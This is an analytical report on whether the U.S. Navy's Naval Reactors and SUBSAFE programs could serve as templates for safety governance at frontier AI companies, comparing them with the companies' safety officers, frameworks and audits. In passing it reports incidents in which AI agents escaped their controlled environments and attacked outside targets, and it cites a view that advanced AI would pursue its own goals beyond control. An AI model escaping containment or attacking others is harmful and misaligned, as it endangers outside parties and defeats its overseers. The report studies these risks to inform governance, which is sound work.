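# Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as templates for governing frontier AI development

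## What are Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, and what is their record?

Naval Reactors is the organisation responsible for the United States Navy's nuclear propulsion, from reactor design to disposal. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, under one director. SUBSAFE, a separate Navy program, began in 1963 after the submarine USS Thresher sank with everyone aboard. It certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover if any gets in. Both programs have strong safety records, and some writers on AI cite them as models for the companies that build the most capable systems.

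Two admirals described the programs to the House Science Committee on 29 October 2003, when Congress was looking for lessons for NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Their statements are a good short account of how the programs work, though both men helped to run them.

### Naval Reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 to develop nuclear propulsion for warships. The Navy designed and operated the ships, while the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian forerunner of the Department of Energy, was responsible for nuclear research and development. According to *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, Rickover saw that he would need authority in both organizations, so he built a joint program that had it. Bowman was then the program's director, Rickover's third successor.

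Rickover ran the program for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve what Rickover had built. The order puts one person in charge of both the Navy's unit and the Energy Department's (Reagan Library, 1982). That person may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The President approves the appointment. The term is eight years, and the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy can shorten or extend it only if both agree. An officer who takes the post is nominated for the four-star rank of admiral.

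The director is responsible for the research, design, procurement, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance, refuelling and disposal of propulsion plants. The director also oversees reactor safety and radiation control, can set and enforce standards, and has a say in choosing and training the people who run the plants. Within the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's senior officer, and has direct access to the Secretary. Congress wrote the order's provisions into law in 1984 and again in 1999. Under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* section, they remain in force until a new law changes them, so a later president cannot end them by withdrawing the order.

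The director's office develops and buys the reactors and also writes and enforces the rules for them, so the director is not an outside inspector. Bowman told the committee that safety should not belong to a separate department that polices everyone else. He kept a small safety analysis section as a last check but otherwise expected every engineer to be responsible for safety. His staff determined which solutions to a problem were technically acceptable, and only then considered how to fit one within the budget and schedule.

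In 2003 Naval Reactors' headquarters of about 380 people oversaw 103 reactors, as many as the whole US commercial nuclear power industry had. Bowman said the Navy's nuclear-powered ships had steamed more than 128 million miles since 1953 without a reactor accident. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in those years, Thresher and USS Scorpion, but neither loss is counted as a reactor accident. By the Navy's account, though, Thresher's reactor did shut down as the submarine flooded.

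### Thresher and the start of SUBSAFE

Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving submarines. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians.

According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the loss of Thresher probably began with her pipes. She had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard. If the rest were no better, she went to sea with more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one of them gave way and flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Salt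 spray then shorted electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could then surface only by blowing the water out of the main ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and choked the flow.

Nobody is certain that this is what happened, and Sullivan himself said that the exact cause is unknown. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, reports that acoustic experts object that any leak at that depth would have made a great deal of noise, which is absent from recordings of the sinking. Something other than flooding may have shut down the reactor. The investigators' wider findings do not depend on what caused the sinking. They found deficient specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures. As Leveson (2016) points out in *Engineering a Safer World*, they also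 found that records of the work on the submarine were incomplete or missing. Leveson, a safety engineer, devotes a chapter to SUBSAFE as an example of a successful program.

The Navy created SUBSAFE on 3 June 1963, 54 days after the sinking, and issued its certification criterion that December. Leveson credits Rickover with ordering his staff to design the program, but Sullivan's history of it does not mention him. SUBSAFE is separate from Naval Reactors' work, and its offices do not handle reactor safety. They belong to the Naval Sea Systems Command, which is responsible for designing, building and maintaining the Navy's ships.

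### What SUBSAFE covers and leaves out

SUBSAFE is meant to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that its crew can control flooding and recover from it. Other Navy programs cover fire, weapons, reactor safety, occupational health and the submarine's ability to carry out its mission. Leveson thinks this narrow scope makes SUBSAFE more practical and easier to accept, because the extra rigour applies only to what a submarine needs to surface and return home.

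Within that scope, the requirements cover design, material, fabrication and testing, and they appear in private shipyards' contracts as well as the Navy's manuals. A senior official reviews the evidence before a new submarine goes on sea trials, and the Navy reviews it again before the submarine may operate without restriction. Separate offices hold technical authority, manage the building program and conduct safety audits, and each can stop the certification until its concern is resolved.

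A certificate stays valid only as long as the Navy maintains it. Any later work on a certified part of the ship goes through re-entry control, a procedure for recording what workers disturbed and how they restored and retested it. The Navy also inspects critical items at fixed intervals, a practice added in 1969 after a request to run USS Queenfish for an extra year before her overhaul. *SUBSAFE* (Lloyd, 2006), a set of slides by a NASA safety official, describes the results of the tests on Queenfish as "surprisingly poor". They indicated that the existing controls were not robust enough.

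About 40,000 people take part in the program, according to Leveson, and a large share of them work for private contractors. Audit teams have twenty to thirty members, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities, so audits are mostly peer review. Auditors look for clear violations of requirements and do not rate individuals. Field staff also help audit headquarters. Every year the headquarters workforce, from apprentices to admirals, attends training that includes a video about Thresher. According to Sullivan, they also listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

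### The record

Sullivan told the committee that the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. He said it had lost only one since SUBSAFE began, Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

The total depends on who is counting. Leveson has fifteen losses up to 1963. Lloyd names sixteen, and the extra one is R-19, which by Cox's account was already in British service when a Canadian warship mistook her for a German U-boat and rammed her. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *A Short History of U.S. Navy Accidents*, which goes back to the Revolution, has at least 23 submarines lost to accident. The causes matter more than the total. Sorted by Cox's descriptions, Lloyd's sixteen come out like this:

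| Cause | Submarines | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or ramming | F-1, O-5, S-51, S-4, S-26, R-19, Stickleback | 7 |
| Flooding, or loss on a deep dive | F-4, S-5, Squalus, O-9, Thresher | 5 |
| Unknown | R-12, S-28 | 2 |
| Grounding | H-1 | 1 |
| Fire and battery explosion | Cochino | 1 |

SUBSAFE is most directly relevant to the five losses in the flooding row. It might also have helped in some of the collisions, since a rammed submarine is more likely to survive if it can still surface.

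Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, on her way home from the Mediterranean. *Submiss* (Bradley, 1999) traces why she sailed without SUBSAFE certification. Overhauls were keeping too many submarines in the yards, and in July 1966 the Chief of Naval Operations approved Scorpion for a trial of shorter, cheaper overhauls. Hers took eight months and cost $3.2 million, including $2.3 million for the reactor, while a standard overhaul took almost two years and cost over $20 million. She returned to sea under a depth restriction and without a working emergency blow system, and the Navy did not expect to certify her fully until 1974.

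Nobody disputes that Scorpion lacked the certificate, but the cause of its loss is disputed. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated, and the court of inquiry also saw no connection with the missing safety work. Leveson thinks one of the submarine's own torpedoes most likely exploded inside the torpedo room. Bradley replies that photographs of the wreck show no torpedo damage, and he suspects flooding through the trash disposal unit in a submarine too run-down to survive it. According to Cox, neither official investigation reached a definitive conclusion. If Bradley is right, the loss is evidence in SUBSAFE's favour, since the Navy put off the work and then lost the ship, but if a torpedo was the cause, we can learn little from the loss about flooding controls. Either way, the Navy was deferring SUBSAFE requirements within four years of adopting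 the program because it wanted more submarines at sea.

The program can also decay while the loss count stays at zero. By the mid-1980s the Navy had gone more than fifteen years without losing a submarine, but audits and a run of component failures had raised concern. A review that started in 1984, and became more urgent after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. After the review, auditors began examining facilities and headquarters as well as individual ships.

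SUBSAFE's hardest test in recent decades came on 8 January 2005, when USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One crew member died and several were injured. People in SUBSAFE reasonably count this as a success, because the pressure hull held, the emergency blow system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

It is much harder to say how many losses SUBSAFE has prevented. The drop from sixteen to one exaggerates the change, because four of the sixteen sank during the Second World War and losses were already rarer by the time the program began, with three in the eighteen years from 1945 to 1963. At that rate the Navy would have lost six or seven submarines in the forty years before Sullivan testified, and it lost one, so something probably did change. SUBSAFE is a good candidate, but nuclear submarines replaced diesel ones over the same period, and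 crews, training and equipment changed too. SUBSAFE never covered surface ships, so they offer a rough comparison. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists six that sank by accident after the Second World War, five of them by 1952 and the last in 1969, so the surface fleet stopped losing ships at about the same time as the submarine force did. Single cases where we can trace the mechanism, such as San Francisco's, are better evidence of cause than the totals are, but we can't tell from them which part of the program did the most good.

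### The features that AI developers could borrow

Rickover told Congress in 1979 that people often asked him how he ran Naval Reactors, hoping for a gimmick. He warned, "Trying to select one aspect as the key one will not work." That warning applies to any proposal to borrow parts of the naval programs. Four parts are the obvious candidates.

An independent technical authority is a person or office that sets technical requirements and does not report to whoever is responsible for cost and schedule. Only this authority may grant a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a requirement.

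A certification boundary is the set of parts and work that a safety certificate covers. SUBSAFE draws it around the structures, systems and components that keep water out or bring the submarine back to the surface.

Objective quality evidence is a recorded statement of fact about an item that is based on observation, measurement or test and that someone else can verify. Under SUBSAFE, a weld cannot be certified without such a record, even if the weld is perfect.

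Personal accountability means named people sign for the work they do, approve or certify. Rickover believed that if you cannot point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, you never had anyone responsible.

Naval crews also follow detailed written procedures exactly, but Bowman insisted that they not do so blindly.

### How a frontier model is made

In the AI case, the thing to be governed is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A company that trains such models is called a frontier developer. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In the first stage of training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model processes enormous quantities of text and other data, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next.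 Engineers don't specify the resulting skills one by one, so the developer has to find out afterwards what skills the model has.

The developer then tunes the raw predictor into a product by training it further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and on tasks, such as programming problems, where a computer can check the result and reward success. The model also learns to refuse some requests during tuning.

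Testing goes on throughout and increases before a release. Staff and outside testers measure the model's skill on standard problem sets and try to provoke harmful behaviour. They also look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon.

Customers almost always use a model through a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A chat window is a simple harness. The same weights can accomplish far more in an elaborate one, such as a coding agent's, which lets the model read files, run commands and browse the web. The developer can keep changing the harness, the instructions or the weights after release, often without the customer installing anything.

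Two documents describe how the developer handles the risks. A frontier safety framework is a published policy that commits the developer to stronger security or tighter limits on use if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. Outside testers contribute to some system cards, but the developer writes both documents and makes the initial judgment about whether a model has reached one of the framework's capability levels.

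## Who cites these programs as a model for AI, and what do they claim?

Few writers on AI cite Naval Reactors or SUBSAFE, and most who do give them only a sentence or two. Writers mention Rickover more often than either program. Some want AI organisations to have a culture like the one he built, and at least one article proposes a new institution modelled on his. Others only want to show that people can run a dangerous technology safely. Detailed proposals to copy a particular naval mechanism, such as SUBSAFE's certification boundary, are very hard to find.

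### A Rickover for the Navy's own AI

The fullest proposal that names Naval Reactors appears to be *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* in War on the Rocks. Two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, wrote it about AI in combat systems around 2019, when the Defense Department was still setting up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They thought the Navy's AI work was small, scientific and lacking in urgency, and was losing the competition for funding to older programs.

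McLemore and Jimenez wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to put one person in charge of the program, with authority over its structure, training and personnel. That person would need military experience and a technical background in AI, but might be fairly junior, since Rickover was only a captain when he took over the Navy's nuclear power work in 1947. They thought the new AI center could give the program a second source of authority, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done for Rickover.

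Their main argument is about speed. The Navy stated a formal requirement for a nuclear submarine in 1947, when it had no nuclear-trained submariners or nuclear shipyards, and USS Nautilus went to sea under nuclear power less than eight years later. They also cite a safety record of more than 6,200 reactor-years without a radiological incident. They want military personnel, rather than the companies that build AI weapons, to oversee them. Operators would study the theory of AI and then train on a particular system, as nuclear-trained sailors do with reactors, and would learn not to trust algorithms blindly. Rigid procedures would not be enough, because shutting down an AI system may be the best way to protect civilians and friendly troops when the situation is confused, but may not be the safest course overall during a fight.

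McLemore and Jimenez proposed an actual institution, but it would do little to govern a frontier developer. They expected private companies to keep leading AI innovation, and their organisation would control only how the Navy used the results. They also wanted a leader who would aggressively promote the program's interests. Rickover did that while enforcing the safety rules himself, but they don't explain how the AI program's leader would handle a system that was both overdue and unsafe.

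The Navy office where both men worked also sponsored *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a study which recommended that the Navy designate a point of responsibility for AI applications, work through the risks systematically and run regular experiments. Its executive summary mentions neither Naval Reactors nor SUBSAFE. A single point of responsibility resembles Rickover's approach, but many organisations have had the same idea, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that Lewis got it from him.

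### SUBSAFE in a footnote

SUBSAFE appears even less in this literature. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) mentions it in one endnote. Scharre, a defence analyst, argues that countries competing to deploy military AI may cut corners on testing. He says armed forces normally tolerate accidents, in reply to people who expect them to be too cautious to cut corners. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32% of service members' deaths.

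His best example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

The endnote cites the US submarine force as an exception. Scharre attributes its extremely low accident rate to rigorous procedures such as SUBSAFE's. The main text adds that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. He recommends better testing and evaluation, and steps to encourage other countries to do the same, but he doesn't propose a version of SUBSAFE for AI.

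SUBSAFE is cited here as a rare example showing that safety is possible. The same armed forces that created it also let the Osprey program skip most of those tests, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get SUBSAFE's results by putting the military in charge of AI. The endnote also states the cause with more certainty than the loss records support.

### Borrowing a culture

Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* makes a broader suggestion, that only a "high-reliability organisation" could deploy autonomous weapons safely. Researchers use that term for organisations that run complex, dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the highly automated Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake and killed everyone on the plane. Scharre reports that the Navy afterwards adopted the practices of high-reliability organisations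 on its Aegis cruisers.

The original research on such organisations covered a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, so it included naval nuclear propulsion. The researchers found that staff worried about failure even when things were going well. Staff also investigated near misses, distrusted simple explanations and, in an emergency, let the person who knew most decide, regardless of rank.

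Some people have asked whether AI companies could work this way, but the discussion is thin, and much of it has taken place on internet forums. LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, has a topic page called *high reliability organizations*, a short summary that the AI model Claude wrote from a single 2022 post. The post's author had spent about ten hours on the subject and thought several of the principles would transfer, especially tracking failures and auditing current practice, but wasn't sure how relevant the research was. AI researchers may not learn of their mistakes quickly, as an aircraft carrier's crew usually does.

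That post suggests that others look into training programs descended from Rickover's. Its author was impressed that his program had trained very young sailors to run reactors with apparently no accidents. The author also suspected that designing new aircraft would be a closer parallel to AI research than the daily work of a carrier, but didn't know where to read about it. Naval Reactors would have been a good place to look, because it designs reactors and trains their operators.

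The post also describes a hospital group that reported cutting its serious safety events to zero over nine years. The author found the zero hard to believe, but later used the case as a rough guide to how long such a change might take. Nine years is a long time for a company that expects to build far more capable systems within a few years. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, by the same writer, recounts a conversation with an acquaintance about what would make an organisation fit to build advanced AI. The acquaintance listed organisations that seemed generally trustworthy and, when asked about Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, said it was adequate too. The writer did not consider Lightcone a high-reliability organisation at all, and the exchange shows how easily people can mistake good intentions and a good reputation for the specific competence that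 the research describes.

Other forum users have been more enthusiastic about Rickover or more skeptical of borrowing from his programs. One commenter would feel much more confident if the culture of Rickover's people dominated AI development, but doubted that this was feasible. The commenter also rejected the underlying idea, arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI would have its own goals and that better control would not solve this problem. Reactors have no goals, so the naval programs offer no experience with it. Another commenter warned that practices copied into an unsuitable setting tend to become empty ritual.

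Calls for a stricter culture have also come from inside the industry. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's product launches. In October 2026, after leaving OpenAI, he criticised the industry in *The Atlantic*. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP report on his article, Robinson was responding to a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets. He blamed the industry's fast, flexible way of working. He proposed several layers of carefully planned safeguards, so that one person's mistake would not lead to disaster.

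Robinson cites nuclear power and aviation in general as models, and AFP's account mentions no naval program, so his argument supports borrowing from an airline or a civilian power plant as much as from the Navy. His view that AI development needs more discipline is still important because he knows how a frontier developer prepares a model for release.

### Two lessons from the same admiral

Interest in Rickover has revived since about 2025, mostly among people who want the American government to build things faster. Much of the writing is by Charles Yang, who founded a think tank on industrial policy and once advised the Department of Energy on AI and supply chains. His essay *Rickover's Lessons*, for the newsletter ChinaTalk, presents Rickover as a master of getting difficult projects done inside a bureaucracy. If the Atomic Energy Commission turned him down, he could answer that the project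 was a Navy priority, and vice versa.

Yang's example of what this achieved is zirconium, which Rickover wanted for encasing reactor fuel. By 1949 the world had produced only about a shoebox of the pure metal, and the commission's contractors were slow to increase production. Rickover got permission to have the work done at a site run by Westinghouse, supervised it closely and opened the contract to other bidders only once the process worked. The Secretary of the Navy asked how Westinghouse had managed it and was told "Rickover made us do it".

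Rickover also stationed technically trained project officers at contractors' sites to report problems directly to him. To keep them from getting too close to the contractors, he told one officer not to go to dinner with them or even let his dog make friends with theirs. The officers helped keep projects on schedule and gave Rickover a way to learn about poor work that a contractor might prefer to hide.

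Rickover is also famous for refusing to relax standards. This is clearer in an article he wrote for government managers in 1979, which Yang reprinted in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Rickover insists on personal responsibility, but he also says that an independent source should check everyone's work, and that managers must face unwelcome facts and make the necessary changes even at considerable cost and delay. He did not expect the article to have any effect, because he thought nobody could learn management from reading about it.

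The writers who cite Rickover choose between these lessons according to what they want:

- *Rickover's Lessons* is mainly about building quickly, as is a ChinaTalk podcast episode from February 2026, in which Yang and the writer Emmett Penney discuss how the government can build hard things.
- *Nine Rules* is more about standards, though Yang uses it to argue about reform of the federal workforce.
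- The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* calls the emphasis on safety perhaps the nuclear Navy's "most extraordinary attribute".
- The forum writers are interested in his training and culture, which belong with standards.
- The War on the Rocks proposal uses both, but speed comes first.

AI is almost absent from the revival itself. *Rickover's Lessons* and *Nine Rules* mention it only in the notes about Yang's career. These essays are useful on how the original Naval Reactors program worked, but they are not support for an AI equivalent.

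Frontier AI developers and navies may need different lessons from Rickover. He had to persuade a reluctant government that a nuclear submarine was possible, and a navy that is slow to adopt AI may need someone like that. Frontier developers already have plenty of money and urgency, so the more useful lesson for them, if any, is his willingness to hold up a project that isn't ready.

### What academic research covers

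Scholars have written much more about nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear power as models for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Hatz searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, then followed up their references. Her search terms paired "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "nuclear governance", "arms control" and "nonproliferation".

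To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear experience. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. She also excluded arguments for extending existing international law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. She sorted the rest by the problem they address:

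| Problem | Nuclear experience | Examples of lessons for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The discovery of fission, the Manhattan Project, the failed Baruch Plan for international control | Secrets leak, so developers should not put off safety work. Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead. |
| International security | Deterrence, arms races, controls on nuclear material | Countries might deter each other by threatening AI infrastructure. Governments could restrict access to advanced chips. |
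| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency, arms control treaties | Inspectors may find chips easier to monitor than software. Copying the agency outright is a poor idea. |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power regulation, liability law, incident reporting | Developers should show that risks stay below set limits. Regulators need technical expertise and a clear mandate. |

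Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ in important ways. Software is intangible and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, and there is no consensus about the risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Her main finding is that the comparison can still be useful as a source of concepts for thinking about strategy, a warning against approaches that failed, and a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require the two technologies to be very similar, but creating a Naval Reactors for AI would, because it would mean copying an institution.

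The review does not mention Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE or Rickover. Hatz's search method partly explains this. SUBSAFE is not a nuclear program, so her search terms could easily have missed a paper about it, and she was not looking for website commentaries like the *War on the Rocks* article. The absence of Naval Reactors is harder to explain, because her definition of the nuclear domain was broad enough to include it and she followed up references as well as searching. She either found nothing about it or found nothing she thought worth reporting.

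The works on domestic safety regulation come closest to the naval programs. One of their recommendations, called affirmative safety, would require a developer to show that its activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance. SUBSAFE also requires proof before it issues a certificate, but Hatz describes affirmative safety as a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation and does not connect it with the Navy. The proposal to copy the nuclear power industry's peer-review body is also based on a civilian model.

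Hatz argues that it is valuable to learn why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The scholars she reviews have done this in some detail for the International Atomic Energy Agency, but she describes no comparable study of Naval Reactors.

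## Could a safety officer inside an AI company hold independent technical authority?

Under SUBSAFE, engineers elsewhere in the Navy decide what counts as safe, rather than the official who has to deliver the submarine on time, and a separate office checks everyone's work. An AI company could copy much of this arrangement with its own staff, but the company could also cancel it as soon as it delayed an important release.

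### How SUBSAFE divides power

According to *Engineering a Safer World*, people in SUBSAFE call its division of authority a three-legged stool. The program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority sets and enforces engineering standards. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and can challenge the other two on their compliance with it.

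A new submarine goes through these steps before its sea trials:

1. The technical authority sets the requirements and approves design options that meet them.
2. The program manager chooses among the approved options.
3. The shipyard does the work and keeps signed records of it, while a Navy office assigned to the yard monitors its performance.
4. The safety office leads an audit of a sample of the work and the records.
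5. The program manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the technical authority's representative and the safety office in the room. Both have to agree that the submarine is ready.

For a new submarine, that senior official is the program manager's superior. The technical authority and the safety office don't make the final decision, but it can't be made without them.

Limiting program managers to approved options keeps safety out of the bargaining over cost and time. If managers could weigh a stronger pipe against a month's delay, they would sometimes choose the weaker pipe. A NASA team that studied the submarine program found that safety requirements were "virtually outside the trade-space" for managers (NASA, 2002). Managers can still choose among approved designs. Vice Admiral Kevin McCoy, who led the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), wrote in a command guide that technical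 authority should provide "a range of technically acceptable alternatives" (NAVSEA, 2012). A manager who is running late can ask for another option, but the engineers have to approve it before it can be used.

To get a waiver, a program manager must send a formal request to the command's engineering directorate. A specialist in the relevant technical area decides on the request under a warrant, which is a formal grant of authority over that area. The specialist discusses the request with the program manager and the safety office, identifies the risk and is accountable for the decision. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy treats departures from technical requirements as exceptions. The directorate has delegated some decisions to field offices and naval shipyards, within written limits.

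These divisions are less clear in practice. When NASA's team visited, the safety office and the managers of submarines already in service reported to the same deputy commander, although the team thought the office kept its independence. *Technical Authority*, a paper about controlling the weight of a new submarine, describes where the system works and where it fails, and includes the view of the program's deputy manager. Leveson adds that the system depends on senior leaders taking SUBSAFE's side when program managers complain that it will stop them from meeting their goals.

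She thinks most of the program's strengths could transfer to private industry, since the Navy's contractors already seem able to meet the requirements. The main difference she sees is in an organisation's basic goals. Control over the requirements also differs. Every organisation that does SUBSAFE work has its own SUBSAFE program director, who answers to the Navy's safety office for keeping the requirements in force there. A shipyard's director cannot rewrite the requirements, because the Navy owns them. A frontier developer has no such customer, so the company that builds the model also writes most of the safety requirements and decides whether the model meets them.

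### Five tests of independence

Everyone in SUBSAFE's three offices works for the Navy, so being on a company's payroll doesn't disqualify a safety officer. What matters is whether the people responsible for cost and schedule can control the officer. Five questions help to settle that:

| Question | Answer under SUBSAFE |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the officer? | The Naval Sea Systems Command grants technical warrants. |
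| Who pays? | The Navy pays the engineers and the program managers alike. |
| Who owns the requirements? | The command's engineering directorate owns them. |
| Who alone may waive them? | The same directorate, or someone to whom it has formally delegated the power. |
| Who can stop work? | The program manager, the technical authority and the safety office can each stop a certification. |

The question about pay covers both the officer's own income and the budget for staff and testing. NASA's team found SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures", because a submarine cannot operate without its certificate. But by 2003 Sullivan was worried that mandatory staff cuts would soon leave his command unable to give submarine programs enough technical support. An AI safety officer could likewise have every formal power but too few staff to judge a request properly.

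Owning a requirement is a different power from waiving it, so a manager who can't get a waiver may still be able to get the requirement rewritten, with the same result.

### Safety posts at the AI companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the post that sounds most like a technical authority. The 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, committed the company to keeping this post and a process for staff to report possible breaches. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to release. In October 2024 Anthropic had given the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone so senior would be hard for the company to ignore, but he also helped run the research he had to judge, and he shared the release decision with the executive responsible for the whole business.

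The company also controls its own requirements. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy lists eight versions up to May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026 that dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate (Anthropic, 2023). A smaller case from October 2024 is easier to compare with SUBSAFE. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had produced better tests and that the risk was minimal, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Six months may well be a better rule, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapse. But Anthropic itself judged how much the missed deadline mattered and then changed the deadline, which a submarine's program manager could not have done.

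Anthropic has given more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to choose most of the company's directors. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which estimate the danger from its deployed models. The reviewers need the trust's approval, and the company must brief the trust regularly. Through these changes the trust learns more about the company's decisions, but they don't allow it to refuse a waiver or stop a release.

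Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject this advice. The group therefore falls well short of a technical authority, since an engineer with a naval warrant makes binding decisions.

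OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, did not change this. The company has to write down why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and the group's recommendations inform that document. Outsiders also have difficulty judging the group's independence. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article from April 2025, reported that OpenAI did not name the members in its updated framework and that the group's leader had been in charge for only two months.

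The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. Peters, reporting for The Verge in 2024, wrote that it could delay a model's launch over safety concerns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee at about the same time. The committee is now part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which gives it responsibility for safety and security practices across the organisation. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee resembles a technical authority in its power to stop work. It is less like one in other ways, since company leaders brief it on their own evaluations and the Safety Advisory Group oversees the detailed requirements.

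A company can also reorganise the specialists who do the testing. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and moved its duties to other groups. This source is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence for the details. The other groups may do the work just as well, but if the account is right, the team had no protection against being broken up.

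Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies on internal councils. It said in April 2025 that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a council that recommends safety measures for highly capable AI. Its chief operating officer co-chaired another council that reviews projects. A chief operating officer is senior enough to stop a project but is also responsible for getting projects finished, and under SUBSAFE those would be separate jobs.

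### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies use a corporate risk management model that many banks use. Research and product teams, the first line, manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are working and report to the board.

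Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes a fuller case for internal auditors. He argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that developers don't seem to follow best practices in risk governance. Auditors who report to the board could tell directors about weaknesses that managers had missed or preferred not to mention.

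Internal audit corresponds fairly well to SUBSAFE's safety office, but nothing in the three lines corresponds to its technical authority. Risk staff can object to a release, but business managers normally still make the decision. Auditors would be good at discovering that a company had quietly skipped a test, though they might do so only after the release.

Schuett recognises that internal audit creates friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can spot bad practices. The Navy also faced the danger of capture. In 1985 it made the submarine safety office an independent organisation within its directorate, and its reviews in that period concluded that safety organisations need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure. Leveson similarly reports that the people who verify compliance must have equal standing with the program managers and the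 technical authority. A few junior auditors reporting to a busy board would not meet that standard.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers four of the remaining practical questions: what auditors should cover beyond individual models, how much technical information they need, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should audit. Outside auditors are easier to keep independent, but the company has to trust more people with its secrets. Frequent audits are more likely to keep up with changes in the models, but they take more of the developers' time.

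### One missing test, a week before release

Suppose a shipyard discovers a week before sea trials that some seawater piping has not had a required pressure test. The test would take two weeks. The program manager can't waive it herself, so she asks the technical authority for a waiver.

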